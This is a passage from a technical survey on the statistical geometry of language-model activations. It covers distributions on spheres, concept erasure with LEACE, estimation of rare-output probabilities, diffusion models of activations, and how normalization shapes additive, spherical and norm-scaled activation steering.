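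$$-\frac{\|Ru - \mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2} = -\frac{R^2 + \|\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{R\,\mu^\top u}{\sigma^2}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on u. The second is the von Mises–Fisher exponent, with m = μ/‖μ‖ and κ = R‖μ‖/σ².

Values of κ are hard to interpret in high dimensions. The cosine t between u and m has a density proportional to $e^{\kappa t}(1-t^2)^{(d-3)/2}$, which peaks where κ = (d − 3)t/(1 − t²). In 4,096 dimensions, even a κ of about 2,700 corresponds to a typical cosine of only 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees.

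The distribution also spreads equally in all directions around m, but real activations don't. A mixture of several such distributions is more flexible. In *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scale image embeddings from CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a common space, to length 1 and fit one component per class. They start each component from the class name's text embedding and choose κ to match the average cosine between that embedding and those of the images provisionally assigned to the class. They report a 13.2 percent improvement over plain CLIP on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, when some classes are much more frequent than others. The method also gives less weight to uncertain images and unlikely classes, so the improvement can't be credited to the distribution alone.

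A Gaussian with a general covariance, conditioned on norm R in the same way, becomes a Fisher–Bingham distribution:

$$p(u) \propto \exp\!\Big(R\,\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}u - \tfrac{R^2}{2}\,u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u\Big).$$

The quadratic term allows different spreads in different directions. With this term, the normalizing constant has no simple closed form and must be approximated numerically, which is awkward in thousands of dimensions.

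Both of these results come from conditioning, which discards every sample whose norm isn't R. Normalization keeps every vector and rescales it. If raw activations are Gaussian, RMSNorm without a gain therefore produces the angular Gaussian distribution (also called the projected Gaussian), scaled to radius √d. With mean zero, its density on the unit sphere is

$$p(u) = \frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{2\pi^{d/2}\,|\Sigma|^{1/2}}\big(u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u\big)^{-d/2},$$

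where Γ is the gamma function. With a nonzero mean, one has to integrate the Gaussian density over all norms, weighted by $r^{d-1}$. For LayerNorm, the same formulas hold inside the zero-sum hyperplane, with d − 1 in place of d.

The difference between conditioning and rescaling can be large. For a two-dimensional Gaussian with mean zero and variances of 4 and 1 along its axes, rescaling gives a density 4 times as high in the first axis direction as in the second. Conditioning on R = 1 gives a ratio of 1.5, and conditioning on R = 3 a ratio of 29. Fitting a Fisher–Bingham distribution to normalized activations can still work well, but its parameters shouldn't be read as the mean and covariance of the raw activations.

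For raw activations, whose norms vary, the natural choice is a Gaussian scale mixture. Each vector is h = μ + s·z, where z is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, and s is a positive random scale independent of z. The density is a weighted average of Gaussians with covariances s²Σ:

$$p(h) = \int_0^\infty \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu,\, s^2\Sigma)\, p(s)\, ds.$$

A corollary of Diaconis and Freedman's bound leads to the special case with μ = 0 and Σ proportional to the identity. If a distribution is unchanged by every rotation and reflection, its first k coordinates are within the distance given by that bound of a mixture of independent Gaussians with a common random variance.

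The scale mixture makes the testable prediction that every projection has the same kurtosis, 3E[s⁴]/E[s²]². If a few directions have far heavier tails than the rest, as one would expect from massive activations that appear only on some tokens, a single shared scale can't describe the data, and those directions or tokens need to be modeled separately.

### Methods that need only means and covariances

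Many methods use the Gaussian model only for its means and covariances, so its failure doesn't matter for them. Whitening, for example, gives any distribution with finite variances an identity covariance, although the whitened coordinates need not be independent unless the data are Gaussian.

Concept erasure, which edits activations so that a given attribute can no longer be predicted from them, is a more surprising example. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a method for removing all information available to linear classifiers, and applies it to gender in BERT embeddings and to parts of speech in language models. Its central theorem is that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because replacing each activation with its class mean never increases a linear predictor's expected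 convex loss, and if the means are equal, the predictor then gives the same output for every class.

The method then looks for the smallest edit that equalizes the means. For an attribute with two values, let δ be the vector of covariances between the coordinates of h and the label. The general formula reduces to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{+}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{+}\delta}\,\delta,$$

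where Σ⁺ is the pseudoinverse. Suppose μ = 0, δ = (1, 1), and the coordinates are uncorrelated with variances 4 and 1. The edit then subtracts (0.2h₁ + 0.8h₂)·(1, 1), so (2, 0) becomes (1.6, −0.4). It relies more on the second coordinate because the attribute explains a larger share of its variance.

The proof for LEACE requires only finite variances, whatever the shape of the distribution, and its pseudoinverse handles the singular covariance that LayerNorm produces. LEACE therefore works on raw, normalized and scaled activations, but its guarantee holds only where it is applied. A later normalization can bring the erased information back, because means that are equal before dividing by the norm can differ afterward.

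For example, suppose every activation has the form (x, 1). In class A, x is −1 or 1 with equal probability. In class B, x is 3 with probability 1/4 and −1 otherwise. Both classes have mean (0, 1), so a linear predictor learns nothing about the class. After each vector is scaled to length 1, the first coordinate averages 0 in class A and −0.29 in class B, and a linear predictor can tell the classes apart better than chance. To erase a concept from the next block's input, one should therefore apply the method after the normalization.

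*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the class means are equal. Ranking is measured by AUROC, the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other, counting ties as half. In the same example, even before normalization, scoring by x ranks a member of class B above a member of class A with probability 0.44, where an uninformative score would give 0.5. If both classes were Gaussian with equal covariances, equal means would make them identical and neither problem could arise. The Gaussian assumption would therefore strengthen the guarantee, but the method doesn't depend on it.

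### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Methods that need a density or a tail probability, such as likelihood scores, depend on the shape of the distribution. So do methods for estimating how often a model produces an output that is too rare to appear in a sample, a problem Wu and Hilton (2024) study in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. A good estimate would help judge whether a model that behaves well in tests might still fail badly once in a billion uses.

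The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers and d = 512, and eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal strings and unordered English words. The tests for each combination used 256 tokens that the model ranks first with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The true probabilities came from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs, while each estimation method could run the model only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times.

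The simplest method fits a Gaussian to the difference between the target token's score and the highest score, then computes the probability that this difference reaches zero. It did barely better than predicting one well-chosen constant for every token, even though Wu and Hilton adjusted the formula to fit the true probabilities.

This is weak evidence about the activations. The highest of 48,262 scores isn't a linear function of the activation, so the difference wouldn't be Gaussian even if the activations were. But the result shows that extrapolating a bell curve from 65,536 samples to one-in-a-billion events is unreliable.

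The second method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, makes weaker assumptions than the first. It splits the activation just before the unembedding into two uncorrelated parts, a component a along a chosen direction and a remainder b. It then treats them as independent and combines every observed a with every observed b, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Its estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target token. The method uses the Gaussian only to choose the direction, which is that of the shortest whitened vector that yields the target token.

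In a pre-norm model, the vector just before the unembedding has passed through the final normalization, so its component a along a given direction and the remainder b can't be exactly independent. If the vector is uniformly distributed on the sphere with d = 512 and a is 5 standard deviations, the remainder has a squared length of 512 − 25 = 487. A remainder paired at random would have a squared length of about 511, making it about 2 percent too long. This error is small, and other dependencies between a and b may well matter more.

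The decomposition clearly outperformed the Gaussian fit, but two forms of importance sampling outperformed both. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the target token more likely, samples them more often, and reweights the results to correct for the oversampling. It needs no assumption about activations, but it fails when such inputs are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of its probability. They therefore still see promise in methods based on activations. Their tests cover only single output tokens and inputs made of independent tokens, so these rankings may not carry over to large models and natural text.

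### Learning the distribution instead

One can also train a network to learn the distribution instead of choosing a formula for it. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples step by step. They call it a Generative Latent Prior and trained it on a billion raw activations from the middle layer of Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

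Before training, Luo and colleagues subtract a fixed mean from every activation and divide by a fixed standard deviation. Differences in norm between activations remain in the data, so the network has to learn them along with everything else. The researchers also leave out the start-of-text token, where the most extreme norms usually occur.

The Fréchet distance measures how far the generated activations are from real ones. The reference is a sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the largest diffusion model reached a distance of 0.53, while the autoencoder's reconstructions scored 1.99. The best attainable value was 0.22, the distance between two samples of real activations. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the diffusion model scored 5.93 and the autoencoder 6.91, with a best attainable value of 2.60.

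These figures can't show that the diffusion model improves on a Gaussian. The Fréchet distance used here is

$$\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big),$$

which depends only on means and covariances. A plain Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the training data would score close to the best attainable value, whether or not its samples had realistic norms.

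A second test is more informative because it uses the language model itself. Luo and colleagues mixed each real activation with an equal weight of noise, used the diffusion model to remove the noise, and put the result back into the 8-billion-parameter Llama. This increased the loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for the autoencoder's reconstruction. But the two tasks aren't equally hard, because the mixture still contained half of the original signal, whereas the autoencoder has to rebuild the activation from a few directions.

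The diffusion model's training loss offers a fairer comparison with a Gaussian. In training, the network receives (1 − t)z + tε, where z is a standardized activation, ε is Gaussian noise and t is a random number between 0 and 1, and it has to predict ε − z. If z were Gaussian, the best possible prediction at each t would be linear. Its average squared error per coordinate can be worked out exactly:

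$$\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^d \sqrt{\lambda_i},$$

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance of z. The linear prediction achieves this error on any data with the same mean and covariance, so a network that does better must have learned something beyond them.

After standardization the eigenvalues average 1, so the Gaussian's error is 1.57 if the coordinates are uncorrelated and less if they are correlated. The curve that Luo and colleagues fitted to their training runs, 0.52 + 435.1·C^(−0.169), where C is the number of arithmetic operations, gives an error of about 0.76 for the largest model. This is lower than the Gaussian's error if the average √λᵢ is above 0.48. For example, if a tenth of the directions held nine tenths of the variance, with equal variances inside each group, the average would be 0.6 and the Gaussian's error 0.94. Computing the actual eigenvalues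 from a sample of activations is easy and would show how much of the diffusion model's advantage comes from the shape of the distribution.

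## What adding a steering vector does when the next layer normalizes

Steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs, instead of retraining it. In the most common method, additive steering, a researcher runs the model on two sets of texts, one that shows a concept such as truthfulness and one that doesn't. The steering vector is the mean activation of the first set minus the mean activation of the second. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations of new text usually pushes the model's answers towards the concept. Too small a multiple has no visible effect, and too large a multiple turns the output into nonsense.

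Steering adds a vector, scaled by a coefficient, to the residual stream. In a pre-norm model, the next block receives a normalized copy of the sum, so it responds to the sum's direction, which the coefficient controls only indirectly.

### Angle and norm after an addition

Let x be a raw activation with norm r, s the steering direction scaled to length 1, and c the cosine between them, which is the concept score of x. If v is the unit vector that points along the part of x perpendicular to s, then $x = r(cs + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,v)$. Adding αs changes only the part along s:

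$$y = x + \alpha s = (rc + \alpha)\,s + r\sqrt{1-c^2}\,v.$$

The norm ratio and the new concept score follow from Pythagoras:

$$\frac{\|y\|}{r} = \sqrt{1 + \frac{2c\alpha}{r} + \Big(\frac{\alpha}{r}\Big)^2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{rc+\alpha}{\|y\|}.$$

Both depend on α only through α/r. The table gives values for an activation with norm 100 that starts out perpendicular to s.

| α | Turn towards s | New concept score | New norm |
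|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14° | 0.24 | 103 |
| 50 | 27° | 0.45 | 112 |
| 100 | 45° | 0.71 | 141 |
| 200 | 63° | 0.89 | 224 |
| 400 | 76° | 0.97 | 412 |

With RMSNorm, the next block receives √d·y/‖y‖ (before the gain), which keeps the change in direction but not the added length. LayerNorm also removes the mean, so any part of the steering vector along $\mathbf{1}$ has no effect on the next block, and the formulas hold for the mean-free parts of x and s.

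The table also shows that the effect saturates. Each further unit of α turns the vector by $r\sqrt{1-c^2}/\|y\|^2$ radians. In the example, this is 0.57 degrees per unit at α = 0, half as much at α = 100, and a seventeenth as much at α = 400. As α grows, y approaches the direction of s but never passes it.

The model's predictions saturate too. Each later block receives a normalized vector, so its output stays bounded, and for very large α the stream at a steered token remains close to αs. The final normalization then removes the factor α, so the scores approach the unembedding's scores for the direction s, regardless of the prompt. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives this limit for a transformer from the same bound on the later outputs.

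Most of their theorems concern a simpler model that has no normalization, in which the scores are a linear function of the activation. Steering then adds α·M(z) to the score of token z, up to a constant shared by all tokens. M(z) is the average log-probability of z after texts that show the concept, minus its average after texts that don't. The logarithm of the token's probability changes at the rate

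$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \sum_{z'} p_\alpha(z')\,M(z').$$

The sum is the average of M under the steered prediction, and it rises with α because steering shifts probability to tokens with high M. The probability of a typical token z therefore rises until the average exceeds M(z), and then falls. Tokens that don't belong to the concept have lower M, so their probability peaks earlier. Only the tokens with the highest M keep becoming more likely, and their total probability approaches 1 as α goes to infinity.

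Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that steering is useful over a range of strengths, where concept tokens have become more likely but the prediction hasn't yet collapsed onto a few of them. The peaks also move with the context, which is a reason not to use one α for all prompts. The theorems assume that each concept is a separate set of tokens and that the model has learned its training data perfectly, but the researchers report that experiments on eleven language models agree with the theorems' predictions. In a real transformer, the limit as α grows is different because normalization keeps the scores finite, so several tokens can keep some probability.

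### One coefficient turns tokens by different angles

The turn depends on α/r, so a coefficient that suits one token can be far too small for another. At α = 100, an activation with norm 100 turns by 45 degrees and one with norm 1,000 by only 6 degrees. The first token of a prompt, which often acts as an attention sink, can have ten times the norm of its neighbours. Raising α to 1,000 would turn it by 45 degrees but turn the ordinary tokens by 84.

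The effect also depends on the starting angle. When α = r, an activation with c = 0.5 turns by 30 degrees and becomes 73 percent longer. One with c = −0.5 turns by 60 degrees and keeps the same norm, because its component along s changes from −0.5r to 0.5r.

Layers differ for the same reason as tokens. If the stream's norm doubles between two layers, the coefficient that turned a perpendicular activation by 45 degrees at the earlier layer turns it by 27 at the later one. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore sets the strength as a fraction of each activation's own norm,

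$$y = x + \alpha\,\|x\|\,s,$$

and tries values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At the top of this range, a perpendicular activation turns by 45 degrees. The rule makes strengths comparable across layers and models, but tokens with different starting angles still turn by different amounts.

Normalization can also weaken a steering vector trained for a specific layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors trained for layers 23 and 24 performed worse than those for neighbouring layers. Training a vector for the point just after layer 25's input normalization instead recovered most of the lost performance.

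A vector added to the stream before RMSNorm reaches the block with length α√d/‖y‖ (before the gain), which varies between tokens, and everything else in the activation shrinks by r/‖y‖. A vector added after the normalization keeps its full length for every token and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. It also enters only that block's input, whereas a vector in the stream remains there for all later blocks. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters. Vectors at other layers pass through a normalization without a comparable loss, so normalization alone can't explain the problem at layers 23 and 24.

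### The case for turning at a fixed norm

If direction is what matters, one could set the angle directly and leave the norm unchanged. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) give several reasons to do this. Additive coefficients are hard to tune because norms grow from layer to layer. Addition can also reach only half of the circle through x and s, while rotation can reach all of it. They also argue that RMSNorm makes any earlier edit "effectively norm-preserving", so rotation is the natural operation.

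If the next normalization removes a change in norm, restoring the norm after an edit to the raw stream makes no difference to the next block. Vu and Nguyen instead edit the scaled activation after each normalization layer. No further normalization comes before the block's weights, so a change in norm there would reach the block.

Angular Steering works in one fixed plane, spanned by the steering direction s and a second axis. It rotates the part of the activation in that plane to a chosen angle and leaves the rest unchanged. This protects the other directions but limits how far the method can steer, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*. If an activation has norm 100 and its part in the plane has length 10, the concept score stays between −0.1 and 0.1, and the angle between the whole activation and s can change by at most 11.5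 degrees.

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, rotate in the plane that contains the current activation and the steering direction, so the method can reach any concept score. If θ is the angle between them and t a number between 0 and 1, the new activation is

$$y = r\left(\frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\frac{x}{r} + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,s\right).$$

This rotates the activation along the great circle between the two directions, reducing the angle from θ to (1 − t)θ and keeping the norm at r. A gate sets t for each token. It computes −tanh(κc), which is high when the activation points away from the concept, and leaves the token unsteered if the result is below a threshold.

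They tested the method on TruthfulQA, using multiple-choice questions and open answers. The score for open answers is the percentage that one judge model rated true multiplied by the percentage that another rated informative.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B, open answers | Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | Qwen2.5 7B, open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.2 | 48.2 | 39.2 | 74.4 |
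| Contrastive activation addition | 40.5 | 49.7 | 43.2 | 68.0 |
| Inference-time intervention | 42.0 | 40.3 | 43.1 | 67.8 |
| Spherical Steering | 53.2 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 77.8 |

The second and third rows show additive methods. Contrastive activation addition edits whole layers, and inference-time intervention edits selected attention heads. You et al. write that both methods consistently reduce the quality of open-ended answers, but contrastive activation addition slightly improved it in Llama. Spherical Steering's gain in the same model came from more informative answers, since the share of true answers barely changed (82.1 percent, compared with 82.3 without steering).

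The improvement in multiple choice is large, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of it comes from the constant norm. The method also uses a gate to adjust its strength for each token, which neither additive method does.

Dalili and colleagues also steer on a sphere, but with a direction that depends on the current activation. They collect examples of desired and undesired behaviour and compute the direction along the sphere from the current activation to each example. The steering direction is a weighted average of the directions towards desired examples minus a weighted average of those towards undesired ones, with nearby examples weighted more heavily. The method moves the activation along the sphere and then restores its original norm. It steers less when the activation already matches the desired behaviour. It also steers less, or not at all, for prompts unlike the examples,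 because the examples provide little information about how to steer them.

They report better results than earlier steering methods in nearly all combinations of four models and three tasks (helpfulness, truthfulness and detoxification), with little loss on unrelated questions. As with Spherical Steering, the methods being compared differ in several ways.

The stated reason for working on a sphere is that norms at a fixed layer and position are so similar. This similarity is an argument against plain addition. If norms have a coefficient of variation of 5 percent, an addition that makes a vector of average norm 41 percent longer puts it about eight standard deviations above the average. Testing whether the unusual length harms the model requires a separate experiment that changes the norm while holding the direction fixed.

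### Changing the norm at a fixed angle

Aparin and Gaintseva ran that experiment. They compared six ways of steering with the same direction s.

| Method | Steered activation | Keeps the norm | Same concept score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | x + αs | No | No |
| Renormalized addition | Plain addition, rescaled to norm r | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | x + αs, with α chosen for each token | No | Yes |
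| Spherical | r(γs + √(1 − γ²) v) | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed rotation | x turned towards s by a fixed angle | Yes | No |
| Scaled spherical | βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) v) | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

Their spherical method sets a target score γ for every token and has no gate, so it isn't identical to You and colleagues' method. Matched addition finds its coefficient by solving the earlier formula for α:

$$\alpha = \gamma\, r\,\sqrt{\frac{1-c^2}{1-\gamma^2}} \;-\; rc.$$

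Matched addition and the spherical method produce the same direction. Addition leaves the part of x perpendicular to s unchanged, and the length of this part must equal √(1 − γ²) times the new norm. The new norm is therefore √((1 − c²)/(1 − γ²)) times the original. If x starts perpendicular to s, matched addition lengthens it by 5 percent at a target of 0.3, 15 percent at 0.5 and 40 percent at 0.7.

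The experiment covered the seven models from the earlier sections and the same four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Aparin and Gaintseva computed each steering direction from 256 pairs of texts and steered the residual stream at every token in a single layer, three quarters of the way through the network. They measured success on the task, such as the share of positive film reviews. To detect damage, they measured perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages, divided by its value without steering, and accuracy on 300 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

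At low targets, matched addition and the spherical method performed about equally well. At high targets, the spherical method, which keeps the original norm, raised perplexity far more and lost more accuracy on MMLU than matched addition did, although the two methods' task scores remained comparable on average.

To confirm that the norm was responsible, they multiplied the spherical result by a factor β, which leaves its direction unchanged. The table shows the average perplexity ratios and the change in task score in percentage points.

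| Target score | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Task change, β = 1.0 | Task change, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a target of 0.7, raising the norm by 20 percent reduced perplexity by a factor of 1.8. The largest increase in the norm gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 runs at that target (the experiment as described, with seven models, four datasets and two data splits, would have only 56 runs). Task scores varied by at most 2.5 points across the four values of β. The norm therefore has an effect that is largely separate from the strength of the concept.

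The norm matters less in practice, because it makes a large difference only when steering is strong enough to ruin the text. A model whose perplexity is 83 times its normal value is as unusable as one at 152 times. At a target of 0.3, steering already achieves about nine tenths of the best task improvement at β = 1, with perplexity 71 percent above normal, and the choice of β hardly matters.

The best value of β is also unknown, because perplexity was still falling at 1.2, the largest value tested. Matched addition at 0.7 corresponds to a β of about 1.4 for activations that start perpendicular to s.

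### Why a longer vector might help

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation's norm limits how much information it can hold. When strong steering adds a concept to a vector of fixed length, less room remains for the other information the model needs to continue the text. A longer vector would restore some of that room.

However, the next block doesn't receive any extra room, because at a target of 0.7 the part of the activation perpendicular to s makes up 71 percent of the normalized vector's length, whatever β is. Their hypothesis could therefore apply only to the stream afterwards.

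When each block normalizes its input, the norm of the residual stream acts as an inverse step size, so lengthening the stream by a factor β has the same effect as dividing every later block's output by β. At β = 1.2, the later blocks contribute 83 percent of their usual amount. Matched addition with a norm ratio of 1.4 reduces this to 71 percent.

Perplexity may be lower because the later blocks, given inputs unlike any in training, write something harmful, which a longer stream dilutes. The first row of the table fits this explanation. At a target of 0.1, the inputs are close to normal, so the later blocks should still write useful output, and diluting it should do some harm. Perplexity does rise slightly with β there, from 1.10 to 1.12 times its normal value. Extra capacity wouldn't explain this rise, because it shouldn't do any harm.

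A longer stream is algebraically equivalent to weaker later blocks, but nobody has tested the inference that those blocks write harmful output. One could test it by keeping the norm at r and reducing the output of one later block at a time. If a few blocks cause most of the damage, weakening only those should lower perplexity as much as a larger β does.

*Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) provides related evidence from models that generate video, in which some tokens have one very large coordinate. Making that coordinate larger increases the number RMSNorm divides by, so the token's other coordinates shrink in the normalized vector and the blocks write less into the stream at that token. Removing the coordinate has the opposite effect. This confirms that changing one part of a vector can alter how much later computation contributes. But in the video models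 the blocks' outputs become smaller, whereas a larger β leaves the next block's output the same and makes the stream longer.

### Two comparisons that disagree

In the same experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva found that plain and renormalized addition behaved very similarly, on the tasks and in perplexity, which seems to contradict the effect of β. Renormalized addition is plain addition rescaled to length r, so these two methods also differ only in norm. If a longer vector reduces the damage, plain addition should be clearly better at high strength. They conclude that restoring the norm doesn't by itself make steering more stable, but they don't explain why the norm matters so much more in one pair of methods than in the other.

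The two pairs treat tokens with large norms differently. Suppose the first token of a passage has sixteen times the norm of the others. A single α that brings ordinary tokens from a score of 0 to 0.7 turns the first token by only 3.5 degrees, so it can still serve as an attention sink. Matched addition and the spherical method bring every token to the target, so they would turn the first token by about 44 degrees. Since every later token can attend to it, the disturbance could spread through the whole passage. The later blocks would then write more harmful output, and diluting that output would help more.

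The results for fixed rotation fit this explanation. Like renormalized addition, fixed rotation preserves the norm, but it turns every token's activation by the same angle, whatever its norm. At high strength, its perplexity was much higher than renormalized addition's. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to differences in how the two methods distribute the steering across tokens, but they don't single out the first token.

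A second possibility is that the additive methods were weaker than intended during the perplexity test. The researchers adjusted α so that the average score on each concept's evaluation texts reached its target, but they measured perplexity on Wikipedia passages. If activations have larger norms in those passages, the same α turns them less, and the additive methods cause less damage for that reason alone. Methods that set the score for every token don't have this problem.

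Two more runs could distinguish between these explanations. If the first token is the cause, leaving it unsteered should sharply lower the spherical method's perplexity. Measuring the concept scores on the Wikipedia passages would show whether plain addition reached its target there.

Contrary to the β experiment, Dang and Ngo (2026) conclude in *Selective Steering* that steering works worse and text breaks down more often when a method fails to preserve the norm. They say the fast implementation of Angular Steering has this flaw, but the formula they give for it preserves the norm. It replaces the part of the activation inside the steering plane with a vector of the same length at the target angle, and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. If the part inside the plane is (3, 4) and the perpendicular part has length 12, the norm is 13. Setting the angle to zero changes (3, 4) to (5, 0),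 and the norm is still 13.

Dang and Ngo take an angle of zero to mean that the activation should stay unchanged. The formula doesn't leave it unchanged, because it sets the vector's angle to zero instead of rotating the vector by zero degrees. Their own method rotates activations by a given angle and steers only certain layers. Either change could explain its better results, so these results are not evidence about the norm.

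### What else moves when the concept score changes

Many activations can have the same norm and concept score. In d dimensions, the unit vectors whose cosine with s is γ form a sphere of dimension d − 2 and radius √(1 − γ²). Rotation along the great circle reaches the point on this sphere nearest to the original activation.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the nearest point isn't always the best one, because a step of the same length can disturb a model more in some directions than in others. They call the unintended change along other directions collateral damage, and measure it for an original activation x and a steered activation y, both of length 1, by

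$$J(y) = (y - x)^\top \Sigma\,(y - x).$$

Here Σ is the average of $hh^\top$ over activations h from a reference text. A change therefore raises J more along directions in which activations are usually large. The COAST method reduces J by moving along the sphere of points that satisfy the constraints on norm and concept score. If Σ is proportional to the identity, COAST gives the same result as rotation along the great circle.

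For example, in three dimensions, let s be the first axis, x = (0, 1, 0), and the target score 0.6. Rotation gives y = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose Σ has ones on the diagonal, 0.5 for the first and third axes, and zeros elsewhere, so activations tend to be large on both of those axes at once. Then (y − x)ᵀΣ(y − x) is 0.40 for rotation. Among unit vectors with the target score, the minimum is about 0.33, at y ≈ (0.6, 0.77, −0.23). This point moves slightly against the third axis, which offsets part of the change along directions between the first and third axes.

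Because Σ contains the mean as well as the variance, the method strongly protects any large component that all activations share. Tokens with very large norms can also dominate Σ if the average includes raw activations, so the choice of reference tokens matters.

Nguyen and colleagues report a correlation below −0.9 between average collateral damage and accuracy on each of six benchmarks for a steered Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. This is weaker support than it appears, because stronger steering increases J and reduces accuracy, which would produce a strong negative correlation even if Σ were a poor choice. Comparing different points with the same norm and concept score would be a better test. Their comparison of COAST with rotation along the great circle comes closer to this, and they report that COAST steers more successfully while preserving performance. COAST increases the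 computation needed to run the model by between 0.9 and 4 percent.

Aparin and Gaintseva also tested points away from the great circle, though without trying to minimize anything. They held the norm and the score fixed and turned the rest of the activation by 0.1 or 0.2 radians towards another direction. Perplexity rose by about 5 percent for the smaller turn and 22 percent for the larger one. It rose most for turns towards directions in which activations vary most, and least for turns towards random directions, as COAST's cost function would predict.

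The conclusion that the great circle is the right path is based on tests of only a handful of directions out of thousands. A direction chosen to reduce the damage, as in COAST, could do better than the great circle.

### Why restoring the norm doesn't make an activation natural

A common argument for preserving the norm is that it keeps the activation within the model's usual range. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt can produce a steered activation.

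Prompts are finite strings of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so they produce only countably many activations. An activation shifted by a random vector has probability zero of landing exactly on one of them. Real steering vectors aren't random, since researchers compute them from the same model, so the proof needs a further step. For any two prompts, the squared distance between the steered activation of the first and the natural activation of the second is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which means that it equals its Taylor series near every point.

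Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first case. A model whose initial weights came from a continuous random distribution therefore has probability zero of producing a match, and earlier work shows that a finite number of training steps doesn't change this. The theorem for difference-of-means vectors requires at least two prompts in each class and a network with smooth activation functions such as GELU. Another theorem shows that when a vector is designed to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ again at the next token.

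The theorem rules out only an exact match, so it is much less informative than it sounds. Adding a vector of length one millionth would also produce an activation that no prompt matches, even though the model would behave as before. Two different activations can also lead to the same output. The proof therefore doesn't support Mishra and colleagues' stronger claim that no prompt can bring about the behaviour of a steered model. Their experiments are more relevant to that claim. They searched for prompts to reproduce steered activations in three language models, and the closest activations they found were still far from the steered ones.

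A steered activation can have the same norm as natural activations and still be far from them. Suppose that natural activations in 4,096 dimensions have a norm of 64 and point in uniformly random directions. Their cosine with the steering direction s then has a standard deviation of 1/64. If an activation is rotated until its cosine with s is 0.7, its norm is still 64, but its cosine is about 45 standard deviations from the average. Real activations vary more along some directions than others, but even if the standard deviation along s were ten times as large, the cosine would still be about 4.5 standard deviations from the average.

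Steering can also break relationships between coordinates that hold in natural activations. Suppose the first two coordinates are always equal, as in (2, 2, 1), which has norm 3. Adding 2 to the first coordinate gives (4, 2, 1), which has norm 4.58. Rescaling to the original norm gives about (2.62, 1.31, 0.65). The first coordinate is still twice the second because rescaling multiplies every coordinate by the same number.

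Restoring the norm of (4, 2, 1) does not change the direction the next block receives, because the next normalization rescales the vector anyway. That direction is still unnatural. Making the activation more natural requires changing its direction again, for instance with a learned model of activations such as the Generative Latent Prior, and this may undo part of the steering.

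## Likelihood scores and the radius of the shell

A steered activation can have an ordinary norm and still point in a direction that natural activations never take. One way to detect such activations, or any input unlike those a model normally receives, is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection by likelihood. This method fits a density p to activations from ordinary inputs and flags a new activation h if p(h) is low. The usual anomaly score is −log p(h) (*Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models*, 2025), and the user flags scores above a threshold, such as the value that only 1 percent of held-out ordinary activations exceed.

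In thousands of dimensions, the likelihood score is very sensitive to an activation's norm but may not change at all when its direction does. A standard Gaussian is the extreme case, because its density depends only on the norm. Under that model, turning an activation towards a steering direction at constant norm leaves its score unchanged.

### A one percent change in the norm

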